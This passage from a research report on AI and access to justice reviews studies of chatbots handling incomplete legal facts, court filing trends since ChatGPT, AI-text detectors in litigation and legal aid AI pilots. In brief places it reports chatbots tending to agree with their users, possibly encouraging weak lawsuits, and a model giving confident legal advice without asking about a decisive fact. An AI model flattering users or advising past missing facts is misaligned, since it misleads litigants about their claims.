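Lou and Shin's own experiment only slightly supports this. They altered 100 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark of law exams in two ways, by adding typing errors every two to four words and by inserting sentences about beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, generally got fewer questions right after these changes. The models were already old in 2026, few litigants make typing errors that often, and Lou and Shin decline to draw firm conclusions. Neither change removed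 a fact that the answer depended on, though missing facts seem to be the more common problem.

### Models that ask for the missing facts

A good lawyer asks for the relevant facts rather than expecting the client to know which ones matter. The obvious reply to Lou and Shin is that a model could do the same, since most chatbots can now hold a conversation.

Zhang and colleagues gave the students' incomplete messages to GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. When the models had no instructions, only 4 to 7 percent of their answers included a statement that necessary information was missing, and 34 to 41 percent simply predicted the court's decision. Much of the rest was general advice, though some of it explained how the answer would depend on the missing fact.

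In one message, a farmer wrote that his neighbour's sheep had eaten his crops and that he had taken a sheep in return. The police mediated, and both sides signed a document. The neighbour later took 500 bundles of his cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5 replied that he could certainly sue for their value and listed the papers to take to court. Its reply included no question about the document's terms, which might have given the neighbour the cornstalks.

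Zhang and colleagues based their main test on 432 Chinese civil judgments. For each judgment, they wrote two versions of a client's conversation with a lawyer, one complete and one without the decisive facts. Ten models had to predict whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. In one condition, the researchers told the models to ask for a crucial fact if it was missing, one question at a time for up to three rounds, while another model played the client. The scores below measure agreement with the real judgments, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

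| Model | Incomplete facts, no questions | Incomplete facts, questions allowed | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| LawLLM-7B (small legal model) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Asking questions raised the scores of eight of the ten models, but none of them matched the score it got with complete facts. For the three highest-ranked models, asking questions recovered between a quarter and two-fifths of the drop in score caused by the missing facts.

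The table partly supports Lou and Shin's prediction. With incomplete facts, Claude Opus 5 lost 0.22 and Qwen3.8-Max lost 0.12, but Opus 5 still did better than Qwen. So people who leave out facts still gain from a better model, though less than people who give it all the facts.

The content of the models' questions mattered more than whether they asked any. Opus 5 scored 0.56 when the researchers arranged the conversation so that the questions drew out the missing facts. It scored 0.39 when the questions missed them, which was worse than with no questions. When Opus 5 wrote its own questions, it failed to produce a useful one in two attempts in about 26 percent of cases. It also often treated complete accounts as incomplete, which could tire a real user into giving up.

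When they had to ask questions, all three leading models did worst on a group of contract cases that includes leases, loans and bank cards. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.24 on this group. Zhang and colleagues think one reason is that these cases often depend on adding up scattered sums of money, and the models had trouble identifying which sum was missing. Debt and rent cases in American courts can depend on the same kind of arithmetic.

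Real conversations would probably go worse, since the simulated client answered relevant questions promptly and truthfully. In a further test where the client first gave a wrong or incomplete answer and then corrected it, Opus 5's score fell from 0.52 to 0.45. The study also used only Chinese cases in which the client was the plaintiff, and it tested whether models could predict a judgment, not whether they could help someone obtain one.

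Organisations can avoid part of the problem without a better model. A form can ask every tenant whether anything in the flat is broken and when she reported it. She doesn't have to guess which facts matter, because a lawyer decided that in advance. Such forms work best in cases with a short list of defenses, such as most evictions and debt suits. A chatbot could then explain the questions and turn the answers into readable prose.

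### A trial in the Los Angeles eviction court

All of these tests start with someone who has already asked for help, but many tenants never do. In Los Angeles County in 2023, more than half of tenants in eviction cases filed no answer and about a third of cases ended in default judgment, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*.

*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) is a registered randomized trial that covers everyone the landlords sue, whether or not they look for help. It tests a redesigned court notice, a link to the case documents, a link to an online tool for filing an answer, and text-message reminders. Each tenant gets a combination of these based on the last digit of the court's case number. The researchers planned to include 20,000 cases in ten groups of about 2,000, and to send the notices and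 messages from April 1 to September 30, 2026. The trial runs until the end of 2027, and the researchers have not yet posted results.

The main outcomes are whether the tenant files an answer, whether the case ends in default judgment or dismissal, whether the tenant gets a lawyer, and whether the court issues the order allowing the eviction. If they can link the records, Bernal and Caspi also want to follow tenants' credit scores and use mobile phone locations to see how soon tenants move and whether they settle somewhere stable.

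About 40 percent of tenants answer under the current notice. The trial is large enough to detect a rise of about 3 percentage points from the new notice and about 2 from the text messages. The unemployment trial could have detected only much larger effects. A clear letter and a text message cost very little, so any effect they have will be a useful benchmark for AI tools that aim to bring tenants into court.

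The trial's registration does not list AI among the things being tested. The Stanford researchers who work with the court are developing AI tools separately and, according to Stanford University, plan to evaluate three of them at the court. One helps court staff find legal errors before they enter a default judgment, the task on which law students did better with an AI assistant. Another collects information from litigants and directs them to suitable legal help, so it will depend on asking the right questions. The third is an online dispute resolution platform that the team is designing with the American Arbitration Association and the company ODR.com. Only the error-checking tool can help a tenant who never responds.

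## Court records since 2022

Court records show real disputes, opponents and rulings, most of which the experiments lacked. They do not show who used a chatbot, so researchers have to infer that from changes in the number of cases after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or from the wording of filings.

### Who sues without a lawyer

Shah and Levy, whose model predicts that cheap drafting will lead more people to file on their own, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding suits by prisoners and mass litigation, such as suits over product recalls. For almost two decades, about 11 percent of the cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4 percent in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. A second set of records shows a similar rise from a higher starting point, from about 14 percent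 before AI to nearly 20 percent in 2025.

Self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490 in 2025, and they account for 59 percent of the growth in federal civil filings. The number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer did not fall. Either most of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued, or lawyers found new clients to replace the ones they lost.

Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff almost doubled, from 19,705 per year before AI to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

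Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by their pre-AI rate of self-representation to see which disputes drew the new plaintiffs. They called the types with higher rates simple and those with lower rates complex. The simple group includes employment discrimination, foreclosure and civil rights suits, and the self-represented share of civil rights suits was already 51 percent. The complex group includes patent, insurance and product liability suits. After 2022 the self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. The federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for the kinds of suit that make up 63 percent of the simple group, but for none of the kinds in the complex group.

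In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest figure for any year before AI. The largest jump was in Vermont, which had about 45 self-represented cases a year before 2022 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking a judge to make the federal immigration agency decide an overdue application. They had found instructions online for drafting the request with AI and filing it in Vermont, where the court is small and moves cases quickly. One widely shared Reddit post described getting a draft from Microsoft Copilot and paying a lawyer on the freelancing site Fiverr $150 to review it.

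Galanter placed most hope in one-shotters who organise. These applicants did so on a small scale by sharing knowledge about courts and judges that usually only repeat players collect. Vermont's cases added less than half a percentage point to the national share, so they do not explain the wider rise.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same increase in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million federal filings. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9 percent afterwards. Their share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before the release and by about three points a year after it, reaching 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

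The share rose from 28 to 36 percent in civil rights cases and from 11 to 20 percent in suits under various other federal statutes. It hardly changed in intellectual property cases. It fell in Social Security and immigration cases, although Shah and Levy list benefits appeals and immigration among the areas with the largest increases. They may mean the number of cases, not the share. The conflict matters because the opponent in those cases is the federal government, a repeat player with one of the largest advantages in the studies of appeals.

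### More paper in the same time

Recent cases are hard to compare with old ones because many have not ended. If half of all cases take six months and the other half take 18, only the six-month cases filed in the spring of 2025 would have ended by December. A researcher who looked only at finished cases would wrongly conclude that courts had become much faster.

Shah and Levy avoid this by giving every case the same amount of time to finish, usually 180 days. They keep only cases filed at least that long before their records end on December 31, 2025, and calculate what share of each group ended within that period, and how. The drawback is that the main results describe only cases that end quickly. They also tried periods of up to a year, but a longer period excludes the newest cases, which are the most likely to involve AI.

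On this measure, self-represented cases end about as quickly as they did between 2015 and 2019, but each case now involves more activity. Shah and Levy counted docket entries (recorded events such as motions, responses and orders) in the 54 of 94 federal districts that publish full records. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each case produced 38 percent more entries, which implies that the typical court also had about 87 percent more of these cases (1.38 × 1.87 = 2.58). Much of the rise was recent, as the increase in entries per court averaged 64 percent over the whole period since late 2022.

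| Docket entries per case, first 180 days | Before AI | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Self-represented, simple types | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Self-represented, complex types | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| Everyone has a lawyer | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |

Activity also grew in cases where everyone had a lawyer. Shah and Levy think lawyers are using AI too, and they see no sign that one side is merely reacting to the other. This fits the contest model, which predicts that when legal work gets cheaper for both sides, each does more of it, with no obvious change in who wins. Shah and Levy warn of an "arms race" that takes up more of judges' time without settling more disputes.

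Before AI, self-represented cases had fewer docket entries than cases with lawyers, and now they have more. These entries include the opposing lawyer's motions and the judge's orders, so the increase could come from the plaintiffs or from the companies and agencies they sued.

### Complaints that look AI-written

None of these figures shows that anyone used AI, so Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on 1,600 federal complaints, 200 chosen at random from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 66 of the 800 since then. The flagged share rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. The complaints came from a public archive that depends on uploads, mostly from attorneys, journalists and researchers, so it underrepresents people without lawyers. The test shows that AI text is becoming more common in federal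 complaints, but not how much of it came from self-represented people.

Cohen-Sasson studied 12,842 complaints from fiscal 2018 to 2025, all filed by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases or suits under other statutes. To detect AI text, the study used three features of writing instead of a commercial detector. AI text tends to have sentences of similar length, overuse certain words, and repeat itself less within a passage. Cohen-Sasson ranked every complaint on each feature and flagged those whose ranks averaged above the 75th percentile.

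Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of earlier complaints that passed the threshold. The net increase was 13.9 percentage points for free-form complaints and 4.3 points for those on court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. For free-form complaints, a stricter threshold gave an increase of 10.3 points and a looser one 15.4. The share of free-form complaints with all three features rose from 2.1 to 8.3 percent, which would be unlikely if the features had become more common independently.

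The flag is still a rough guide to any single complaint. Flagged complaints made up 17.5 percent of the free-form cases that had ended, but the net increase was only 13.9 points, so perhaps one in five flagged complaints would have passed the threshold without AI. The unflagged group must also include people who used a chatbot for research or rewrote its draft, so comparing the two groups compares complaints with visible AI drafting to all others.

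The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 citations to cases and statutes per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. The count would include fabricated cases as well as real ones.

The plaintiff's name was also more often new to the sample in flagged complaints (79.4 percent) than in the others (70.2 percent). It is therefore unlikely that most flagged complaints came from habitual litigants using AI to file more suits. Some people new to the sample may still have sued before in another kind of case or another court.

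The surge did not consist mainly of poor litigants. Federal courts waive the filing fee, now $405, for people who swear they cannot afford it. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 percent before ChatGPT to 35.9 percent afterwards. Waivers were slightly more common among flagged complaints than unflagged ones (27.3 against 24.4 percent), but the difference could be due to chance.

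More poor people still went to court because the total grew so much. Applying the waiver rates to Cohen-Sasson's quarterly averages gives about 1,760 plaintiffs with fee waivers per quarter before ChatGPT and 2,310 afterwards, a 31 percent rise. The number who paid the fee rose 72 percent. AI may therefore have brought more people to court at every income level while widening the gap between those who can pay and those who cannot.

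### How the cases ended

Self-represented plaintiffs rarely won before AI and still rarely do. The table gives Shah and Levy's figures for self-represented cases that ended within 180 days.

| Result | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

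Shah and Levy conclude that outcomes have not noticeably changed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* gives a more hopeful reading, that self-represented people now lose less often and settle more. But dismissals also rose, so the combined share of losses and dismissals fell from 79 to 76 percent, much less than losses alone did.

The change is larger in absolute numbers. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. The records do not give settlement terms, so some plaintiffs who settled may have received very little. The 180-day window also leaves out plaintiffs who win later.

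Cohen-Sasson's results look worse for AI users. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged free-form complaints that had ended and 53.6 percent of the unflagged ones. Almost 48 percent of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39 percent of the others. Plaintiffs in flagged cases did not win more often either, though the numbers are small. They won three of the 47 flagged cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side (6.4 percent), compared with 28 of 333 in the unflagged group (8.4 percent).

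These win rates seem much higher than Shah and Levy's because Cohen-Sasson divides wins by judgments, while Shah and Levy divide them by all cases that ended in the window. If, of every 100 cases, 1 ended in a win and 13 in a loss, Cohen-Sasson's method would give a win rate of 1 in 14, or 7 percent, rather than 1 percent. The two studies roughly agree on wins.

The difference in dismissals may partly come from timing. Cohen-Sasson counts every case that has ended, without a fixed window, and acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending. This probably affects flagged complaints more, because AI drafting became more common each year, so flagged cases are newer on average. Suppose 60 of every 100 cases end in dismissal after six months and the other 40 settle after 18 months, whether or not AI drafted the complaint. Suppose also that 70 percent of the flagged cases and 30 percent of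 the unflagged ones are between six and 18 months old, and the rest are older. Dismissals would then make up 83 percent of the finished flagged cases and 68 percent of the finished unflagged ones, although AI made no difference. A fixed window like Shah and Levy's would remove this distortion.

Cohen-Sasson offers three possible explanations for the difference, if it is real. Federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot can supply citations more easily than the plaintiff's facts. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker claims. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, which may persuade someone that a poor claim is good. The data cannot separate these explanations, but the experiments in which laypeople left out decisive facts make the first one plausible.

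### How weaker cases can hide a benefit

AI could be helping the people who use it even if the success rate is stable. The selection effect that made older win rates hard to interpret is stronger here, because the number of plaintiffs nearly doubled in three years. Suppose that before AI, 1,000 people sued without a lawyer and 200 got a settlement, and that after AI, 1,800 people sue and 360 get one. The success rate is 20 percent both times, but very different explanations could fit these invented figures.

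| What AI does | 1,000 people who would have sued alone anyway | 800 new self-represented plaintiffs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps each user, but attracts weaker claims | 240 succeed (24%) | 120 succeed (15%) | 20% |
| Changes only the number of suits | 200 succeed (20%) | 160 succeed (20%) | 20% |
| Harms each user, but attracts stronger claims | 160 succeed (16%) | 200 succeed (25%) | 20% |

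In the first row, AI raises an existing plaintiff's chance of success by a fifth, but the weaker new claims cancel out the gain in the statistics. The third row could happen if many newcomers had good claims and would previously have hired a lawyer. Some of those 800 would then be worse off than before, even though the figures look the same.

Shah and Levy expected cheaper filing to attract weaker claims and were surprised to find little sign of it. Their stable results could mean that the new claims are as good as the old ones, or that better drafting makes up for worse claims. Cohen-Sasson's comparison is also hard to interpret. A newcomer who files with AI and loses may do worse than the average self-represented plaintiff, but she might not have filed without it. Compared with not filing, she has lost the filing fee and her time, while a similar plaintiff who settles has gained the whole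 settlement.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to measure the strength of each claim independently of how well the plaintiff presented it. Shah and Levy plan to study the text of complaints, including how often they cite nonexistent cases. Cohen-Sasson suggests having experts rate the merits of a sample.

Even then, these records would be of little use for measuring the gap between one-shotters and repeat players. They show whether the plaintiff had a lawyer, but the studies do not sort defendants by size or experience, so a self-represented plaintiff might be suing a city, a national bank or a neighbour.

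### AI in state courts

Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, because these handle more than 90 percent of American civil litigation, charge lower fees and have simpler rules. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes the first attempt to measure AI drafting in state courts, a study of four courts published in November 2026. In Santa Clara County, California, almost no complaints showed signs of AI in 2022, but more than a third of those examined in 2026 did. The figure for San Francisco is also above a third, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

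The rise has been steepest among people without lawyers. In Santa Clara, the share of their complaints showing signs of AI rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of lawyers' complaints showed such signs. Lawyers may also use AI in ways that are harder to detect, such as research or editing a firm's standard text.

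The figures for both counties exclude debt collection, probably because a few companies file thousands of nearly identical complaints, changing only the name, account and amount. Software could produce those complaints long before ChatGPT, and their fixed wording gives a detector little evidence to judge by. Including them would also let a few firms' templates dominate the average. The exclusion makes the estimate for other disputes more useful, but it omits the cases in which one-shotters most often face a repeat player. Georgetown Law cites other research that found corporate filers in state courts using AI, particularly for debt collection, and warns that AI could greatly increase bulk filing.

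The Stanford study measured drafting and did not track how the cases ended. Its co-author Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor, thinks AI "could improve the quality of complaints" for people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. He also worries about unreliable arguments that cite real cases. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the same institute who did not work on the study, told reporters that litigants will have to adjust their expectations if AI helps them draft but not win.

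### How far to trust the detectors

The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and often repeats standard wording, so detectors have less variation to analyze. Companies may also have trained their detectors on little or no legal text.

To calibrate the detectors, the Stanford team started with documents that almost certainly involved AI. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of cases in which judges criticised someone for citing nonexistent authorities. The team combined nearly 1,000 filings with fabricated citations with comparison documents to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. They then estimated how many new complaints were more like these filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. People who file invented cases are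 probably among the least careful AI users, so the method may miss well-edited AI text. The researchers describe their estimates as conservative.

Georgetown Law criticises Shah and Levy for relying on Pangram, a detector whose workings are secret. The benchmark they cite for its accuracy did not include legal text. Other detectors have wrongly flagged writing by people whose first language is not English, a serious flaw when many self-represented litigants are immigrants. Detectors also miss paraphrased text, and in one test paraphrasing reduced a detector's accuracy from 70.3 to 4.6 percent.

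In Shah and Levy's sample, Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints written before ChatGPT was in wide use, so false alarms on legal text cannot explain a rate of 18 percent in 2026. But the sample contains few complaints by self-represented people, and false alarms on immigrants' writing could still be a problem in their filings. Georgetown Law mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented filings.

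The 18 percent may be too low, because there is evidence that Pangram misses a lot of AI text in specialist writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested a newer version on mathematics and found that it caught only about a third of AI-written proofs when given text extracted from PDF files. A detector with few false alarms but many misses can show a trend if its miss rate stays steady, but it gives a poor estimate of the total.

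Using a detector against a particular opponent is riskier. Federal prosecutors in Texas ran a defense team's filings through Pangram and told the judge that the case had become "defense by ChatGPT", according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media. The defendant, an immigrant, faced charges over registering to vote and voting. His lawyer Mario Herrera disputed the label but said that he and his co-counsel had turned to AI under time pressure after his co-counsel had a medical emergency. Some of their filings had already disclosed the AI use. The detector gave the prosecutors, who are repeat players in court, a way to discredit the defense's filings without answering the arguments.

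### Other explanations for the surge

Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group of courts without AI for comparison. Shah and Levy say they do not claim to have shown cause and effect, only that the pattern is hard to explain without AI. In their conclusion, they go further and call the increase "technology-driven".

According to Georgetown Law, economic hardship could explain the surge at least as well. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on payments get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. On this view, the number of simple cases rose and the number of complex ones did not because poorer people tend to have simple cases, while patent holders and investors can afford lawyers. Georgetown Law also dates the start of the upward trend to 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

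The Great Recession offers a smaller precedent. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites court statistics in which self-represented filings rose nearly 13 percent from 2007 to 2013. Georgetown Law, using Shah and Levy's data, puts the rise between 2008 and 2012 at 42 percent. By comparison, filings in 2025 were 79 percent above the average before AI.

If debt were the explanation, the number of self-represented defendants in federal court should also have risen, because people sued over unpaid debts are defendants. That number fell. Economic trouble could still create plaintiffs, such as borrowers who sue a lender over a foreclosure or a collector over harassment. But the share of plaintiffs with fee waivers fell, which suggests that poverty was not the main cause, though many people who pay the fee still can't afford a lawyer.

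Georgetown Law's political explanation fits the data better. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost 70 percent of its attorneys. People these agencies once protected may have had to sue for themselves, and self-representation rose strongly in civil rights cases. This could explain part of the jump in 2025, the largest in any single year, but not the rise in fiscal 2024, which ended four months before the administration changed.

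AI and these other pressures may also have worked together. A person with a new grievance and no agency to take it up is more likely to sue if a chatbot can write the complaint. The Vermont filings are a direct example, because people used AI to draft lawsuits over long delays at the immigration agency.

### People who are sued

Most one-shotters in debt and eviction cases never chose to go to court. The number of self-represented defendants in federal court fell by 16 percent, when it should have risen if chatbots were leading many more people to answer lawsuits they would otherwise have ignored. The fall doesn't prove that chatbots had no effect, because creditors and landlords may have sued fewer individuals in federal court, or more of those individuals may have found lawyers. Federal courts also hear few ordinary debt and eviction cases.

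The Stanford study of state courts can't show whether tenants and debtors use AI when they are sued, because it examined the complaints that plaintiffs write and not the answers that defendants file. None of these studies tracks how many defendants answer or how many lose by default, which are the measures that matter for tenants and debtors. The Los Angeles eviction trial will track both, but it is testing notices and text messages, not AI.

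AI may be less useful to defendants than to plaintiffs. A plaintiff has already decided that she has a grievance and can take weeks to write about it with a chatbot, while a defendant has to read and understand court papers and respond by a deadline. A chatbot can explain a confusing procedure only if the defendant decides to ask. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* reports that David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote several of the works described earlier, attributes low participation to confusion, cost, the lack of a lawyer and the difficulty of finding tools online.

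Many defendants who never respond to a debt suit would have grounds to contest it. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted a default judgment. In 37 of them, they found errors that the collector should have corrected before judgment. An answer from the defendant, even a clumsy one written by a chatbot, would have put those claims in dispute.

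## Legal aid organisations

A legal aid lawyer can ask the tenant about her broken heating, which chatbots often fail to do, and can also represent her in court. But legal aid organisations turn away about half of the eligible people who ask for help. If AI let the same staff take more cases, it could narrow the entry gap without leaving anyone to face a lawsuit with only a chatbot.

### Chien and Kim's field study

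The most detailed evidence comes from *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025), by Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, and Miriam Kim, a partner at a California law firm. The paper combines a survey of 202 legal aid professionals with what Chien and Kim believe was the first field study of lawyers using generative AI. They gave 91 people paid AI tools for one to two months. The tools were GPT-4, the legal assistant CoCounsel, and Gavel, which turns documents into fillable forms, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*.

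Everyone in Chien and Kim's pilot got the AI tools. Some participants, chosen at random, also got "concierge" support: office hours, tailored training, help by email and weekly examples of what colleagues had done. Because there was no group without AI, the experiment can measure the effect of the support but not of the tools.

The survey found that 21 percent of legal aid professionals already used generative AI, including 47 percent of the men and 17 percent of the women. If those percentages cover the same respondents, only about 20 to 35 of the 202 were men, so the men's figure is imprecise. The gap still matters because about three-quarters of legal aid staff are women, according to Chien in Talk Justice's *Results From the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* (2024). By the end of the pilot, Chien and Kim found no significant difference between men's and women's results, but with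 so few men they could easily have missed one.

Sargeant gives the main results for the whole group.

| What participants reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Used generative AI more during the pilot | 86% |
| Some gain in productivity | 90% |
| Medium or significant gain in productivity | 25% |
| Greater satisfaction | 63% |
| Intended to keep using the tools | 75% |
| As concerned about the technology as before, or more so | Over 70% |

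The 90 percent figure is the one that news reports lead with, but about two-thirds of participants reported only a small gain.

Participants with support did better than the others on every measure except comparative usage. The difference was statistically significant on five of nine measures, and on three after Chien and Kim adjusted for earlier use of AI. Law360 reports that 88 percent of the supported group described positive effects, compared with 62 percent of the rest. But Kim provided some of the support herself, so the people she helped may have rated the tools more generously.

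Participants mostly chose tasks where a mistake would do little harm, such as summarising documents, doing preliminary research, writing first drafts and translating. The director of the Innocence Center summarised trial records with CoCounsel. A manager at Legal Aid of North Carolina used Gavel to turn a power of attorney template into a form for volunteers. Others used GPT-4 to brainstorm discovery requests.

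Bréyon Austin, who took part through a free drop-in clinic in San Francisco, describes on Talk Justice how the tools changed a one-hour appointment. Clients need much of the hour to explain why they have come, and a volunteer lawyer might then spend 20 minutes or more researching local rules. With AI the research took moments, though lawyers still had to check it. The clinic used the extra time to talk with clients for longer, which probably improved the appointments but did not make room for more.

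### What self-reported productivity leaves out

Chien and Kim's published measures are participants' own reports of their work and do not show how many more cases an office took, how many clients it served or whether those clients won. A lawyer who saves an hour on a memo may take another client, write a longer memo or go home on time, and would truthfully report higher productivity in each case.

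Sargeant's review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds research, describes several evaluations outside legal aid in which the time AI reportedly saved was lost to other work or had no demonstrated effect on productivity. Civil servants in the UK's Department for Business and Trade who tried Microsoft's Copilot reported saving an average of 1.3 hours on each document drafted. The evaluators found no evidence that this made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement. Some social workers who used AI to transcribe meetings said their managers began to expect longer assessments, which took up the time they had saved. When Hertfordshire police tested software that drafted witness statements, checking the drafts took as much time as the software saved.

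### How many legal aid workers use AI

The most widely quoted figure on AI in legal aid is that 74 percent of organisations use it, twice the rate of the wider legal profession. It comes from *The AI Advantage*, a May 2025 survey of 112 legal aid professionals by Everlaw, which sells software for searching documents in lawsuits and gives it free to qualifying nonprofits. Everlaw's partners on the survey were the National Legal Aid & Defender Association, the volunteer-lawyer platform Paladin and the blog LawSites.

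LawSites described the 74 percent as a share of organisations, but it is based on how often respondents said they personally used AI. A respondent who occasionally polishes an email with ChatGPT counts as a user even if her office has no AI system.

The comparison figure, 37 percent, comes from Everlaw's separate survey of 299 legal professionals and covers people "actively using generative AI". The legal aid figure covers any kind of AI and includes the 28 percent of respondents who used it only occasionally. Only 40 percent of the legal aid respondents used AI at least once a week. If "actively" means roughly weekly, the two groups use AI at nearly the same rate. Joanne Sprague, who runs Everlaw's program for nonprofits, says in Talk Justice's *Why Is Legal Aid Embracing AI Faster Than Other Legal Professionals* (2025) that the comparison is not exact and the survey is not representative.

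On the same programme, Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation says that when her organisation asked about AI use, it found that many individuals used AI but few organisations had adopted it. Tripp thinks managers are wary partly because government agencies have used older predictive software in ways that harmed legal aid clients, for example in deciding food stamps and unemployment benefits. Behnke (2026), in *Innovating for Access*, found a similar split in interviews from late 2025, with some organisations already building intake tools and others unsure where to start.

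Legal aid lawyers have probably not fallen behind other lawyers in trying AI. The survey can't show that they have moved ahead, or that their tools are as good as a large firm's.

### Intake and triage

Many of the organisations that have gone further started with intake, the first conversation, when staff find out what the problem is and whether the person qualifies. In Virginia, seven paralegals and two attorneys handle about 18,000 calls a year, and callers wait up to two hours, according to Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way*. Virginia is piloting software that classifies problems callers describe aloud and suggests where to send them. Oregon is preparing online forms that ask follow-up questions. A legal aid office in rural Missouri lets people type their problem in their own words and correct the software's interpretation.

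Everlaw reports that Legal Aid of North Carolina, which hears from 300,000 people a year and has 200 attorneys, is testing a voice system that answers at any hour in several languages. None of these four organisations has published figures on whether more people got help.

Sargeant reviews a 2021 Australian study that shows why such figures should be broken down by group. Justice Connect, which matches people with free lawyers, used a language model to sort requests by area of law. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false matches, the model scored 0.67 overall but 0.54 for older people. The gap appeared even in the areas of law that the model handled best. An office that looked only at the average could speed up intake for most applicants while sending many older ones to the wrong team. The model was much older than today's, but no British study has made the same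 check on a newer one.

### Tools that answer questions

In British Columbia, the nonprofit People's Law School runs Beagle+, a chatbot that answers questions from a library of legal information. Sargeant reports that it got about 70 percent of 42 difficult questions right before launch. After the developers revised its instructions and content, it reached more than 99 percent on 5,300 conversations that lawyers reviewed. Real users probably asked easier questions than the testers did, so the gap between the two figures does not precisely measure the improvement, but the lawyers' reviews are far better evidence than most projects have.

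Alaska's court system built a chatbot to answer questions about a dead person's estate and tested it on 91 questions. Reviewing the answers took more work than the team could sustain, so the team cut the test to 16 questions. The chatbot is now live, and the court has published no final accuracy figure.

Lone Star Legal Aid in Texas began using two chatbots daily in spring 2026, one for legal research and one for office policies. A third, for the public, was not yet ready that September, as Ayala (2026) reports in *From Pilot to Practice*. The organisation collects feedback from staff but has not reported time saved or clients served.

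A prototype for the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino drafts letters demanding that the other side act or pay. Its developers forecast that it would save 1.5 to 2.5 hours of staff time per client, according to Stanford Justice Innovation, a site run by Stanford's Legal Design Lab. By summer 2026, none of the five legal aid tools that student teams had built with the lab was ready for wide release.

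### British advice organisations

Sargeant counted 45 AI tools in or close to the British justice system, 27 of them in live use. Only seven had a public evaluation, and government bodies had evaluated their own tools in three of those cases. Advice charities and similar organisations were the main developers of just five tools.

The best-known AI tool in this sector is Caddy. Local branches of Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice, built it with a government AI team. Caddy uses Anthropic's Claude to draft answers to advisers' questions from the charity's own guidance. In a randomized trial, the developers sent some advisers' questions to Caddy and others to a supervisor, as before.

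Caddy's answers ran to about 400 words and took roughly four minutes, including checking, and reviewers judged 80 percent of them good enough to pass on unchanged. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice, and more than one and a half times as likely to say that the client's problem had been resolved.

That last result is the closest any of these deployments comes to measuring what happened to clients, but it is the adviser's impression, not a record of the outcome. The published account, a blog post, omits the trial's size and how the team analysed it. Citizens Advice has nevertheless rolled Caddy out to six offices and planned to expand it nationally in 2026.

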